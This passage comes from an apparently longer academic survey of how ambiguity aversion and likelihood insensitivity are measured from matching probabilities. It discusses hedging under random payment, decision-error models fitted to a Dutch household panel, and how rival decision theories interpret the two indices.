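*Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity* (Aoyama and Hanaki, 2024) repeated the three main treatments at four Japanese universities, with prizes of 1,000 and 1,020 yen. The target sample size gave a 90% chance of detecting the original effect.

| Group | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 50.0% (42 of 84) | 35.5% (39 of 110) |
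| Two decisions, drawn first | 28.7% (25 of 87) | 45.5% (51 of 112) |
| Two decisions, drawn last | 25.3% (22 of 87) | 40.5% (45 of 111) |

In Japan, strict aversion was slightly but not significantly more common with random payment. With the two random-payment groups combined, the rate was 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval about −4 to 19). A halving of the rate, as in the Netherlands, is far outside this interval. The Dutch and Japanese effects differ by 31 points, with a standard error of about 9, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

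Aoyama and Hanaki also ran their own design, which compares answers to the same question rather than one answer with two. Everyone answered two questions, each a choice between a known 45% chance of winning and a bet on one of the two colours in a box of unknown composition. One group knew in advance which question would count. For the other group, that information was in a sealed envelope. If people hedged, fewer of the envelope group should have chosen the known chance. Instead, 62.1% of that group chose it over red and 64.7% over black, against 55.6% and 52.6% of the group that knew which question would count. Neither difference was significant.

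Aoyama and Hanaki suggest that the Dutch participants behaved differently because more of them integrated their choices. This is a conjecture, since neither experiment independently measured whether participants did so. In earlier studies of other decisions, the share of people who considered each choice separately ranged from 28% to about 70%. Random answers don't easily explain the difference, because they should have lowered the rate of strict aversion in Japan too. Hedging is therefore a real possibility in any experiment with random payment, but the amount of hedging in one group of participants is a poor guide to the amount in another.

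### What the remedies cost

The surest remedy is to ask each person for only one decision, which removes the hedge. If the participant chooses which colour to bet on, choosing the known bag then reveals aversion whatever she believes. But choosing the unknown bag reveals little, because she may think her colour is more likely. Baillon, Halevy and Li describe the resulting trade-off, in which a researcher who wants to observe more than aversion must assume either that people isolate their choices or that they consider both colours equally likely. Researchers also cannot measure a from a single decision.

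A compromise is to give each person a full choice list for one event and to assign different events to different people. With only one event there is nothing to hedge against. Take an integrating participant who judges by the worst case and thinks the event's chance is at least p. An answer of m gives her a worst-case chance of winning of

m · p + (1 − m²)/2,

which is highest at m = p, her true matching probability. The formulas for b and a use only averages, so a researcher can apply them to the average answers of six separate groups.

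Asking each person about only one bet makes the estimate of the average a less precise for a given number of people. If answers to the same bet vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, estimating the average a with a standard error of 0.05 takes 576 people, 96 for each bet. If everyone answers all six, and the six answers vary independently, 96 people are enough. Separate groups can still show whether a is higher for one source than for another, or higher among older people than younger ones, but not which individuals are insensitive, so a researcher cannot relate a person's own a to the shares she owns.

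Drawing the paid question first takes almost no extra effort and lets researchers keep all six answers. It also prevents participants from gaining by answering strategically, as they can when choices are chained. But it protects against hedging only if participants satisfy statewise monotonicity, and the Dutch participants who integrated their choices apparently didn't.

Participants might be more likely to treat each choice in isolation if the questions were presented differently. Baillon, Halevy and Li deliberately put all the questions on one page, which made the hedge easy to see, and they leave open whether separate pages or unrelated tasks in between would reduce hedging. Aoyama and Hanaki cite an experiment on known risks in which random payment distorted choices when participants saw them as an ordered list on one page, but not when they saw them one at a time in random order. This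 is a reason to measure matching probabilities with single choices rather than lists, and to mix the events so that a bet and its opposite don't follow each other.

Giving participants more explanation may not help. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that participants chose as they did partly because they did not fully understand the problem. Further clarification moved their choices towards the predictions of ambiguity-aversion models, even where those choices were also consistent with subjective expected utility. Because these models can predict hedging when payment is random, clearer instructions about the payment rule could lead more of the ambiguity-averse participants to give neutral-looking answers.

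## Separating insensitivity from decision errors

Hedging requires a participant to think hard about the payment rule, but many survey respondents think too little. They misread a question, lose interest or click the wrong option. These errors affect the insensitivity index a more than the aversion index b, because an answer unrelated to the event does not vary with the event's likelihood.

### Random answers

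Suppose a share r of a person's answers are random and average one half, and the rest are her true matching probabilities. Her average answer for an event is then

m' = (1 − r) · m + r/2

If m = t0 + t1 · P, the new line has a slope of (1 − r) · t1 and starts at a height of (1 − r) · t0 + r/2. The measured indices are therefore

a' = r + (1 − r) · a

b' = (1 − r) · b

The person from the earlier examples has a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. If a quarter of her answers are random, a researcher will on average measure a = 0.55 and b = 0.075. If half are random, the averages are 0.7 and 0.05. If all are random, the averages are 1 and 0 whatever her attitudes, so pure noise looks like complete insensitivity without aversion.

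A single random respondent can differ widely from those averages. In the Dutch survey's chained choices, the lottery's chance of winning went from 50% to either 10% or 90% after the first answer. The online appendix by von Gaudecker and colleagues shows that the sequence is symmetric around 50%, so someone who tossed a coin at every choice would have an average matching probability of 0.5. But half of her matching probabilities would be below 10% or above 90%, and their standard deviation would be 0.36. When a is calculated from six of them, it has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.88, so a coin tosser may seem perfectly sensitive or have an a of 2, which should be impossible.

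### Errors that average to zero

Other errors are as likely to raise an answer as to lower it. Someone whose true matching probability is 0.45 might answer 0.40 one day and 0.50 the next. These errors do not change the average a or b of a large group, but they make each person's indices less reliable. If the six errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of s, the resulting error has a standard deviation of √6 · s, or about 2.4 · s, in a and about 0.8 · s in b. With s = 0.1, that is 0.24 for a and 0.08 for b.

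Near the ends of the scale, errors can't average to zero, because no answer can be below 0 or above 1. An ambiguity-neutral person might err by 0.2 in either direction with equal probability, with her answers cut off at 0 and 1. For an event with P = 0.1 she answers 0.3 or 0, which averages 0.15. For P = 0.9 she answers 0.7 or 1, which averages 0.85. The line through these averages has a slope of 0.875, so a is 0.125 even though she is fully sensitive.

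The effect is smaller for moderate likelihoods. If she considers three events equally likely and her errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.29, typical of the noisiest Dutch respondents, the six bets give an a of about 0.10. So the limits of the scale explain only a small part of the high values that surveys find.

### Answers from 2,177 Dutch adults

The largest attempt to separate errors from attitudes is the Dutch panel study by von Gaudecker and colleagues. They invited 2,773 people who handled their household's finances and collected six waves of paid choices between November 2018 and May 2021. Expected earnings were €51 per hour. They dropped the 2% of responses in which someone chose the same option throughout and finished unusually fast. They also required at least two usable waves per person, which left 2,177 people and between 1,702 and 1,991 responses per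 wave.

The table shows the average matching probabilities for the survey's seven bets on the value of €1,000 in the stock index. The last column gives respondents' average estimate of how often the event had happened in the past, for the events they were asked about.

| Value after six months | Average m | Frequency, 1999–2019 | Respondents' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than €1,100 | 0.36 | 24% | 31% |
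| Less than €950 | 0.36 | 28% | 22% |
| €950 to €1,100 | 0.56 | 48% | 47% |
| At most €1,100 | 0.52 | 76% | |
| At least €950 | 0.56 | 72% | |
| Less than €950 or more than €1,100 | 0.42 | 52% | |
| More than €1,000 | 0.50 | 63% | 52% |

The first three rows are the single events, and the next three are their opposites. The single events average 0.427 and the opposites 0.50, so

b = 1 − 0.50 − 0.427 = 0.07

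a = 1 − 3 · (0.50 − 0.427) = 0.78

Calculating the indices for each person and then averaging them gives an a of 0.81, and rounding in the table is enough to explain the difference.

Violations of set-monotonicity help show how much of this insensitivity is error. In eight pairs of these events, one event contains the other, and respondents gave the smaller event the higher matching probability in 14% of cases. In a typical wave, 55% of respondents did so at least once. Von Gaudecker and colleagues counted a violation only when the two intervals did not touch, and they treat violations as evidence of errors rather than preferences.

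Violations were more common when respondents thought the two events had been closer in frequency. "At most €1,100" contains both "less than €950" and "€950 to €1,100". Respondents thought it had happened 69% of the time, against 22% and 47% for the smaller events. They broke the rule in 10% of cases for the pair with "less than €950" and in 24% for the pair with "€950 to €1,100". Errors added to a true matching probability would have this effect, since a small error can reverse the order of two answers that are close together.

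But the relationship is weak across all eight pairs. The simplest regression predicts violations in 17% of cases if a respondent judged the two events equally frequent, and in 13% if she judged them 50 percentage points apart. Some respondents may have answered carelessly whatever the events were.

The average matching probabilities also contain a violation. They are 0.56 for "€950 to €1,100" and only 0.52 for "at most €1,100", although the second bet wins whenever the first one does. The same reversal appears in all five waves listed in the online appendix. With almost 2,000 people per wave, errors that average to zero would have cancelled out, so some respondents must have misjudged one of the bets in a consistent direction, perhaps because "at most €1,100" sounds like a bet on poor performance.

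### A model that includes errors

von Gaudecker and colleagues assume that each matching probability consists of a true value, m*, and an error:

m(E) = m*(E) + ε, where ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The true value lies on the line t0 + t1 · P, and a third parameter, σ, measures how erratic a person's answers are. The values of b below are twice the researchers' figures for aversion.

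If the choices place m(E) between l and u, the model gives that interval a probability of

Φ((u − m*) / σ) − Φ((l − m*) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For instance, with m* = 0.45 and σ = 0.1, a respondent has a 38% chance of an answer between 0.4 and 0.5, but only a 0.6% chance of one between 0.7 and 0.8. The likelihood of all her answers in a wave is the product of these probabilities over the seven events. A computer then searches for the values of t0, t1, σ and her beliefs that make this product as large as possible.

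Three probabilities describe her beliefs: those she gives to more than €1,000, more than €1,100 and less than €950. The others follow by subtraction. In the search, beliefs must be proper probabilities, and t1, t0 and 1 − t0 − t1 can't be negative, which keeps a between 0 and 1 and b between −a and a.

Decision errors of the median estimated size still leave a clear pattern in choices. At the median estimates (a = 0.6, b = 0.06 and σ = 0.076), a respondent choosing between a bet on an event she considers 50% likely and a lottery with a 50% chance of winning takes the ambiguous bet 36% of the time. She takes it 95% of the time if both chances are 25%, and 1% of the time if both are 75%.

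Six numbers are a lot to estimate from seven answers. In a quarter of all responses, the estimated σ was below 0.01, so the line fitted almost perfectly. People are unlikely to be that precise. More plausibly, the model fitted some of their errors by adjusting its estimates of their beliefs. When the researchers held each person's t0, t1 and σ constant across waves, the average σ rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Part of this increase reflects real changes between waves, which this version of the model counts as errors.

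### Why the model's a is lower

The average a is 0.58 in the model, well below the 0.81 from the plain indices. The average b hardly differs, at 0.07 in the model and 0.08 from the indices. Von Gaudecker and colleagues explain that violations of set-monotonicity raise a in the plain indices but raise σ in the model.

That explanation is incomplete, because errors that average to zero don't change the average of the plain index. If the model's assumption about errors were exactly right, 0.81 would be close to the correct average. The researchers note that without the limits, and with interval midpoints as data, their method gives the plain indices, so the gap must come mainly from the limits.

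One of these keeps a from exceeding 1. The online appendix reports that 26% of the plain estimates lie above the permitted region and 11% below it. Judging by the published percentiles, capping a at 1 would lower its average by roughly 0.1, less than half of the gap.

The limits on beliefs probably account for much of the rest. Suppose a respondent gives 0.75, 0.35 and 0.25 for events 1, 2 and 3, and 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45 for "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3". The plain indices are a = 0.8 and b = 0.03. But a = 0.8 implies a line with a slope of only 0.2, and answers as far apart as 0.75 and 0.25 fit that line only if she believes event 1 has a probability of 125% and event 3 a probability of −25%. If her beliefs must stay between 0 and 1, the least-squares line is steeper, with a = 0.70. The plain method implied at least one such impossible belief in four out of ten responses.

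Errors spread answers out, and a model with limited beliefs can fit the extra spread only by making the line steeper or σ larger. It therefore tends to underestimate a for highly insensitive people. More data per person did not close the gap. When the researchers combined all the waves, the model's average a fell to 0.52, while the plain index's average stayed at 0.81. They still had to estimate new beliefs from the seven answers in each wave.

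The lower figure could still be right if errors pull answers towards the middle, as random answers do. About 55% of the answers would have to be random to turn a true average of 0.58 into 0.81. In this survey, a person who tossed a coin at every choice would break set-monotonicity in about 39% of pairs. Even if coin tossers caused every violation, they would make up only about 36% of the sample, and the average a of everyone else would be 0.70. But respondents may also drift towards 50% without contradicting themselves, or misjudge particular bets. For example, if misjudgement raised the average answer for "at most €1,100" by 0.1, the plain a would fall by 0.1. The true average could therefore be between just under 0.6 and about 0.8.

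### Four types of respondent

To describe how the three numbers combine, the researchers sorted respondents into four groups with the k-means algorithm, which puts people with similar values together. They used the estimates that assume attitudes stay constant over time. The numeracy index in the table has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Type | Share | b | a | σ | Numeracy | Average age |
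|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near ambiguity-neutral | 30% | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 54 |
| Ambiguity-averse | 27% | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.14 | −0.20 | 55 |
| Ambiguity-seeking | 23% | −0.11 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 57 |
| High noise | 20% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.29 | −0.72 | 65 |

The high-noise group broke set-monotonicity in 25% of pairs, about twice as often as the others, and its estimates also changed most from wave to wave. The researchers say that this group's choices reveal little about attitudes to ambiguity, so its estimate of 0.47 for a means very little. Plain indices would instead tend to make erratic people look highly insensitive.

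A large σ could mean that someone chooses carelessly or that a straight line describes her attitudes badly, as von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022) acknowledge in *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*. They favour carelessness because people in the group with large σ are older, less educated and less numerate, and such people also do worse on other demanding tasks. This argument is reasonable, but these people might also have attitudes that a straight line cannot capture.

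The number of groups is partly a matter of choice, since one statistical criterion favoured three and another favoured 14. With three, the ambiguity-seeking group merges into the others, and with five or eight, the new groups lie between the original four. People within each group also differ a great deal, so the groups are better seen as regions of a continuous distribution than as four kinds of people.

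Estimating decision error (σ) separately changes which groups appear insensitive. The plain a is about 0.075 higher among the oldest respondents than among the youngest. In the model, the oldest respondents' a is only 0.034 higher, which is not significant, while their σ is significantly higher, by 0.05. Much of what looks like insensitivity in old age may therefore be error. The plain a is about the same for women and men, but the model gives women a higher a (by 0.032) and a lower σ (by 0.015). According to von Gaudecker and colleagues, these two differences offset each other in the plain a.

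When they grouped people by the plain a and b alone, averaged over all waves, only 58% were assigned to a type that matched their original one. The figure was 80% in the later version of the study, which added a measure of error to the plain indices. Much of the benefit seems to come from measuring errors at all, rather than from the exact estimation method.

### Are the differences between people stable?

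If a and b measure lasting traits, a person's estimates should be similar the next time she takes the survey. To check this, von Gaudecker and colleagues regressed the estimates from the last three waves on those from the first three. A slope of 1 would mean that a person whose a is 0.1 higher than another's in an early wave is, on average, also 0.1 higher in a later one. The raw slopes were only 0.25 for b, 0.36 for a and 0.32 for σ. Large studies of risk aversion find similarly low stability, with correlations over time between 0.13 and 0.48.

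Errors reduce these slopes even if nobody's true a changes. The variance of a in a single wave is about 0.084. If 0.030 of this came from lasting differences between people and 0.054 from errors, the raw slope would be 0.030/0.084, or 0.36.

The correction uses a second early wave as what economists call an instrument:

corrected slope = Cov(later wave, second early wave) / Cov(first early wave, second early wave)

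If errors in different waves are independent, they drop out of both covariances. In the example, both covariances are 0.030, so the corrected slope is 1. The researchers averaged over all such combinations of waves. They also applied a similar correction when comparing bets on the stock index with bets on the average temperature of the coming winter, which respondents made in November 2019.

| | Later waves, raw | Later waves, corrected | Climate, raw | Climate, corrected |
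|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, model | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| a, model | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| σ, model | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| b, plain index | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| a, plain index | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

After the correction, none of the slopes over time differ significantly from 1. Errors distort the plain a far more than the plain b, whose raw slopes are almost the same as the model's. If a study measures the plain a only once and finds that it predicts little, the reason may be that the measurement was too imprecise.

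However, the correction only removes errors that are independent across waves. The table shows that σ is also a stable trait, so people who answer erratically in one wave tend to do so in the next. A high corrected slope is therefore evidence that something about a person is stable, but not that it is insensitivity. Suppose everyone has a true a of 0.4, but half of the sample answers randomly 40% of the time in every wave. Their measured a averages 0.64 in each wave, while the others average 0.4. The corrected slope is 1, and a researcher would conclude that people differ in their insensitivity, when they differ only in how carefully they answer.

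For climate, b transferred completely and a only partly. The average a was also 0.05 higher than for the stock index, possibly because one event was badly worded. A bet on a winter no more than 0.5°C colder than usual should be at least as attractive as a bet on a warmer one, since it wins in more cases. But the average matching probability was 0.49 for the first bet and 0.52 for the second, and 24% of respondents broke set-monotonicity for this pair. In English translation, the explanation of the first bet reads as though it would also lose if the temperature rose by more than 0.5°C. If this wording lowered the bet's average matching probability by 0.05, it raised the plain a by the same amount.

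### Predicting further choices and shareholdings

The design of the Dutch survey allowed a test of the model. Respondents whose earlier choices had caused them to skip the question preselected for payment answered it at the end, knowing that it would determine their payment. The researchers had not used these final choices to estimate anyone's attitudes, so they could check which method predicted them better. The model predicted them substantially better than the plain indices did, particularly for people with a high plain a.

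This is good evidence that many of the highest values of *a* reflect errors, but weaker evidence that the model's average of 0.58 is correct, because limits that prevent extreme estimates can improve predictions for individuals even if they make the group average too low.

The types also predict who owns risky assets such as shares, funds and bonds. In the sample, 20% held such assets directly. The table compares each type with the near-neutral group. The adjusted figures control for age, gender, education, income, wealth, risk aversion and numeracy.

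| Type | Difference in ownership, percentage points | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-averse | −23 | −8.3 |
| Ambiguity-seeking | −10 | −1.6 |
| High noise | −18 | −5.4 |

Only the ambiguity-averse type's adjusted difference is clearly significant. Administrative records of people's assets led to the same conclusion about this group. This would be expected if dislike of ambiguity kept people out of the stock market, but other differences between the groups could also explain it. In the raw figures, the high-noise type owns fewer risky assets. Because plain indices often give erratic people high values of a, a researcher without a measure of errors might wrongly conclude that insensitivity keeps people from investing.

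### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to exclude people whose answers contradict each other. Large surveys differ on whether to do this. In the Dutch data it would remove about half of the respondents in each wave, even ignoring the extra bet on more than €1,000. Exclusion also assumes that those who remain have the same attitudes as those who leave, which is unlikely. If a person considers three events equally likely, the matching probabilities of a pair and of one of its members differ by (1 − a)/3. With σ = 0.1, someone with a = 0.2 will put the two in the wrong order about 3% of the time, and someone with a = 0.8 about 32% of the time. The rule therefore removes insensitive people more often than equally careful sensitive ones, which makes the sample look more sensitive than the population.

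Excluding people whose plain indices fall outside the permitted limits does not remove all the errors. Among the Dutch responses within the limits, the median a was still 0.8 and the average σ was 0.07. Someone who answers randomly can pass by luck, and someone who says "50%" to everything always passes.

Repeated measurement works even if people's answers are inconsistent, but they have to come back. The Dutch comparison over time could use 1,859 of the 2,177 respondents. The method corrects relationships, such as the one between *a* in one wave and *a* in another, but doesn't improve individual estimates of *a*. It also leaves the average *a* unchanged, so it can't show whether a group is insensitive or merely careless. Repeating the bets within one session would be cheaper, but people may remember their earlier answers or stay tired throughout, in which case the errors are not independent.

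An explicit error model keeps every participant and gives each person her own a, b and σ, but it needs more assumptions. The Dutch model assumes a straight line, errors of the same average size for every event, and errors that don't lean in one direction. The reversed averages for "at most €1,100" show that the last assumption fails for at least one bet. The model also treats insensitivity and error as separate, which may be wrong if cognitive uncertainty (people's doubt about which option is best for them) causes both.

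The limits on a and b are assumptions as well. The model cannot describe the consistent person whose matching probability is always P², because her plain indices are a = 0 and b = 0.44. It has to assign her a higher a, a lower b or errors she did not make. When von Gaudecker and colleagues allowed people to over-respond to likelihood, the average a fell by only about 0.01, and 97% of respondents stayed in the same type. But they kept a below 1 and beliefs between 0 and 1, the limits that lower the average a most. Both limits are reasonable for any one person, but they bias the average of many imprecise estimates because those estimates can err in only one direction.

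A researcher estimating a group's average *a* should therefore report both the plain index and the model's estimate, along with the rate of set-monotonicity violations. The model is better for comparing individuals, provided that she treats *a* as unknown for anyone with a large σ.

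## What the aversion number means under different models

A researcher can calculate a and b from matching probabilities without choosing a theory, but she needs one to explain what they measure. Economists often interpret b as preference (how much someone dislikes ambiguity) and a as perception (how much ambiguity she sees). This interpretation varies among the leading theories. In one, b mixes preference with perception. In another, both numbers measure attitudes. In a third, a is close to zero for small prizes, however much ambiguity a person sees.

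### From the line to a range of probabilities

The alpha-maxmin model gives weight α to the worst probability a person considers possible and 1 − α to the best. In its most popular version, she has only partial confidence in her ambiguity-neutral probability P. She holds back a share e of the total probability, which could all belong to the event or not belong to it at all, so the range runs from (1 − e) · P to (1 − e) · P + e. Because the model assumes expected utility for known chances, the matching probability is the weighted average of the two ends:

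m = α · (1 − e) · P + (1 − α) · [(1 − e) · P + e] = (1 − e) · P + (1 − α) · e

This is the familiar straight line, with t1 = 1 − e and t0 = (1 − α) · e. Substituting these into the definitions of the indices gives

a = 1 − t1 = e

b = 1 − 2 · t0 − t1 = (2α − 1) · e

So a is the width of the range, or perceived ambiguity, while b is that width multiplied by an attitude that runs from −1 to 1. Solving for the attitude gives

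α = (1 + b/a) / 2

The person from the earlier examples, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, has α = 0.625. She thinks an even event has a chance between 30% and 70%, so her matching probability is 0.625 · 0.3 + 0.375 · 0.7 = 0.45, the same as before.

Since α lies between 0 and 1, b cannot exceed a in absolute value. If a is zero, the worst and best cases coincide, and α is undefined because her choices contain no information about it. If a is small but not zero, the estimate of α is very sensitive to measurement errors. Someone with a = 0.05 and b = 0.04 has α = 0.9, but overestimating a by 0.05 lowers the estimate to 0.7.

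### Two measures of aversion, two rankings

Both b and α could reasonably be called ambiguity aversion, yet they can rank people in opposite orders.

| | a | b | α | Range for an even event | m for an even event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-range person | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 40% to 60% | 0.45 |
| Wide-range person | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 10% to 90% | 0.40 |

The wide-range person has the higher b and the lower α. She gives up more to avoid ambiguity because she sees four times as much of it, although she puts less weight on the worst case. If both people considered a range of 25% to 75%, the narrow-range person would have b = 0.25 and the wide-range person 0.125. b is the better guide to how people treat the bets they actually face, but α is better for predicting what they would do if they saw more or less ambiguity, provided the model is right.

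A stricter definition avoids choosing between the two rankings. In *Ordering Ambiguous Acts*, Jewitt and Mukerji (2011) call one person more ambiguity averse than another only if she prefers a known lottery to an ambiguous option whenever the other person does. For bets on events, her matching probability must never be higher than the other person's. The narrow-range person's line, m = 0.05 + 0.8 · P, crosses the wide-range person's line, m = 0.3 + 0.2 · P, at P = 0.42, so neither person is more averse by this definition. When Jewitt and Mukerji compare people in the alpha-maxmin model, they hold the set of probabilities fixed. The lines are then parallel, and α and b give the same ranking.

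Decision errors affect α more than b, because random answers lower b and raise a. If 30% of the narrow-range person's answers are random, her measured a averages 0.44 and her b averages 0.07, which gives α = 0.58 instead of 0.75. The same errors give the wide-range person a = 0.86 and b = 0.14, so her α is also 0.58. The two people no longer differ in α, but b still ranks them as before.

### What the shape of the range assumes

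The equation a = e holds because the popular version gives every event a range of the same width. To see what happens without that assumption, suppose a person thinks each of the three events in the six-bet design has a chance between some lower limit and some upper limit, and write L and H for the averages of these limits. The chance of a pair then lies between 1 minus the upper limit of the remaining event and 1 minus its lower limit. Putting the resulting matching probabilities into the formulas gives

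b = (2α − 1) · (H − L)

a = 3 · (L + H) − 2

The index b is still attitude multiplied by the average width of the ranges. But a now depends on where the ranges are centred, not on how wide they are. In the popular version, a wider range for an unlikely event also has a higher centre, because the range extends further above P than below it. With e = 0.4 and P = 1/3, the range runs from 20% to 60%, so its centre is 40%.

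A person might instead consider ranges of 10 percentage points on either side of 1/3. If she looks only at the worst case, her b is 0.2 and her a is 0. A researcher using the popular version would conclude that she sees no ambiguity, and could not calculate her α. Her b is also larger than her a, which the popular version rules out.

There is evidence against symmetric ranges of this kind. If the range extends a distance d on either side of P, then

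m = P − (2α − 1) · d

and a person with a fixed α either avoids ambiguity at every likelihood or seeks it at every likelihood. Most people don't behave like that. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, found that the alpha-maxmin model best explained choices about gains in a representative American sample. A single α was enough for all likelihoods, but the ranges had to be asymmetric for unlikely and likely events. According to Dimmock and colleagues, the data rejected symmetric ranges, as well as models in which people look only at the worst case or only at the best. This supports the asymmetry of the popular version, though not necessarily its assumption of equal width.

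Without a restriction on the ranges, many values of α fit the same answers. If someone's matching probability is 0.45 for an event and 0.45 for its opposite, she may consider a range of 45% to 55% with α = 1, 30% to 70% with α = 0.625, or 0% to 100% with α = 0.55. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) calls this a long-standing identification problem and proposes a broader theory whose parameters have unique values, but a researcher who has only matching probabilities still needs an assumption about the ranges.

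### Decision weights and second-order beliefs

Prospect theory and source theory explain the same line without assuming a range of probabilities. A person may be quite sure that an event has a 50% chance and still give it less weight than a known 50% chance, because she dislikes bets on that source. In these theories, the line's height and slope both come from her weighting curve, so b and a both measure attitudes. Matching probabilities from a single source cannot distinguish this explanation from the alpha-maxmin one, since both predict the same line.

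In their 2018 paper on natural events, Baillon and colleagues call the second index, a, "insensitivity/perception", leaving open whether it reflects perceived ambiguity or a preference about the source. Henkel argues that if a reflects perceived ambiguity, helping people see less ambiguity in the stock market should make them respond more to likelihood, whereas if it reflects a preference, such help should have much less effect.

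In the smooth model, a person has second-order beliefs, meaning that she considers some possible values of the event's chance more likely than others. P is the average of these values. Write p for the possible chance, u for the utility of the prize and φ for the function that the model applies to expected utility. Her matching probability then satisfies

φ(m · u) = E[φ(p · u)]

For a small prize, this gives approximately

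m ≈ P − (A · u / 2) · Var(p), where A = −φ″/φ′

A measures the curvature of φ, which represents her attitude to ambiguity, and Var(p) measures the spread of her beliefs. The event and its opposite have the same variance, so adding up their shortfalls gives

b ≈ A · u · Var(p)

Again, b combines attitude with perception, and it also depends on the prize. For the person in the earlier example, who thought an event's chance was either 0.2 or 0.8, the variance is 0.09. With A = 1 and u = 1, the approximation gives b = 0.09, which matches the exact calculation.

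The insensitivity index a, by contrast, is approximately zero, because an event and its opposite have equal shortfalls, which cancel when the researcher subtracts one average matching probability from the other. The index becomes substantial only when the prize or the curvature is large. The table shows results for a person who considers every combination of chances for the three events equally likely, with φ(v) = −exp(−v).

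| Utility of the prize | b | a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Her beliefs are the same in both rows, so a cannot measure perceived ambiguity alone. If φ were a straight line, both indices would be zero however spread out her beliefs were. In the alpha-maxmin model, by contrast, someone with α = 0.5 has b = 0, but a still reflects the width of her range.

Newer smooth models make the separation harder. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) starts from a version of the smooth model in which both perception and attitude can change with the level of utility, so a larger prize could change choices through either one. To separate them, the paper defines a narrower class of preferences in which the attitude function stays the same and only the probabilities vary.

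### Choices that could tell the models apart

One test needs only the two indices. Let s be the average shortfall P − m for single events and c the average shortfall for pairs. Then b = s + c and a = 3 · (c − s). For someone who never seeks ambiguity, neither shortfall is negative, so a cannot exceed 3 · b. The same limit holds in a smooth model where φ is concave throughout. The person with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 exceeds this limit, as would someone with the median estimates from the Dutch survey, a = 0.6 and b = 0.06. The smooth model can describe such people only if φ is concave in some places and convex in others. Their answers might also have drifted towards 50%, which would raise a even if ambiguity had no effect.

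Researchers could also vary the prize. In the alpha-maxmin model, and in models with decision weights only, a matching probability is the same for €10 and €1,000. In the smooth model, it usually changes. But people may have a separate utility function for ambiguous bets, which could also cause a change, so a change would not prove the smooth model right.

Losses provide a third test. If a person's range and α are the same for losses as for gains, the worst case for a loss is the highest probability, so

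m = (1 − e) · P + α · e

For the person with e = 0.4 and α = 0.625, the line for losses is 0.25 + 0.6 · P. At even odds, she finds the ambiguous loss as bad as a known 55% chance of the same loss, so she avoids ambiguity for losses as well as gains. But people tend to avoid ambiguity for gains and seek it for losses, as Dimmock and colleagues also found. The alpha-maxmin model can accommodate this with a different α for losses, but that adds an attitude parameter.

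The models also make different predictions about saving. Jewitt and Mukerji studied people whose risk aversion doesn't change with wealth and whose future income becomes more ambiguous. They call a change in income more ambiguous if a more ambiguity-averse person would need more compensation to accept it. Saving stays the same in their alpha-maxmin case and rises in their smooth case.

Portfolio choices can show whether attitudes have a kink. In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues had participants divide their wealth among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state. One state had a known chance of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. A participant who held equal amounts of the assets that paid out in those two states had no exposure to ambiguity.

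Suppose a subject thinks each of the two ambiguous states could have any probability from 0 to 2/3, and has α = 0.55. She puts a weight of 0.367 on whichever of these states pays her less and 0.30 on the other, so she holds equal amounts of the two assets unless one costs at least 22% more. In a smooth model with symmetric beliefs, she holds equal amounts only when the prices are equal.

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 participants in this experiment. For each model, they calculated how much of the budget a participant would have to be wasting for the choices to fit. Expected utility with equal probabilities fitted 28.6% of participants with less than 10% waste. A kinked model, which includes alpha-maxmin, fitted 39.6%. Probabilistic sophistication, in which people assign a single probability to each state but need not follow expected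 utility, fitted 44.8%. In a direct comparison, the kinked model did better for 42.9% of participants and probabilistic sophistication for 44.8%, so neither model describes everyone.

The best-fitting α was usually just above 0.5, which Dembo and colleagues interpret as mild aversion. But the weights in the example would be the same for someone who considers only the worst case and thinks each ambiguous state has a probability between 30% and 36.7%. An α near 0.5 can therefore reflect a mild dislike of a wide range of probabilities or a strong dislike of a narrow one. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model directly, because its ambiguity parameter and the scale of utility affect choices only through their product.

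### Mixing bets

Instead of inferring the range from a, a researcher can look for it in choices that let people protect themselves against ambiguity. Schmidt (2025), in *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets*, gives each participant lottery tickets to divide between an event and its opposite. If she puts a share x of them on the event, her chance of winning the prize is

x · (1 − k) if the event happens, and (1 − x) · k if it does not.

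The researcher sets k, the belief at which an ambiguity-neutral person would find the event and its opposite equally good bets. Someone who thinks the event is more likely than k should put everything on it, and someone who thinks it is less likely should put everything on its opposite. A participant who chooses x = k has the same chance of winning, k · (1 − k), whether or not the event happens, so she has hedged completely.

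Suppose k = 0.4 and a participant thinks the event's chance is between 30% and 70%. Her worst-case chance of winning is 18% if she puts all her tickets on the event and 12% if she puts them all on its opposite. Putting 40% on the event and 60% on its opposite guarantees a 24% chance, so someone who looks only at the worst case will split her tickets. Repeating the task with different values of k reveals the mixing interval, the range of k over which she splits them.

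The table also includes the variational preferences model. A person with these preferences looks for the worst case too, but adds a penalty to probabilities she finds implausible, so they influence her less.

| Model | Mixing interval | Typical split |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-neutral | a single point, P | none, except at P |
| Worst case only | the whole range | complete hedge |
| Alpha-maxmin, α above 0.5 | (2α − 1) times as long as the range | complete hedge |
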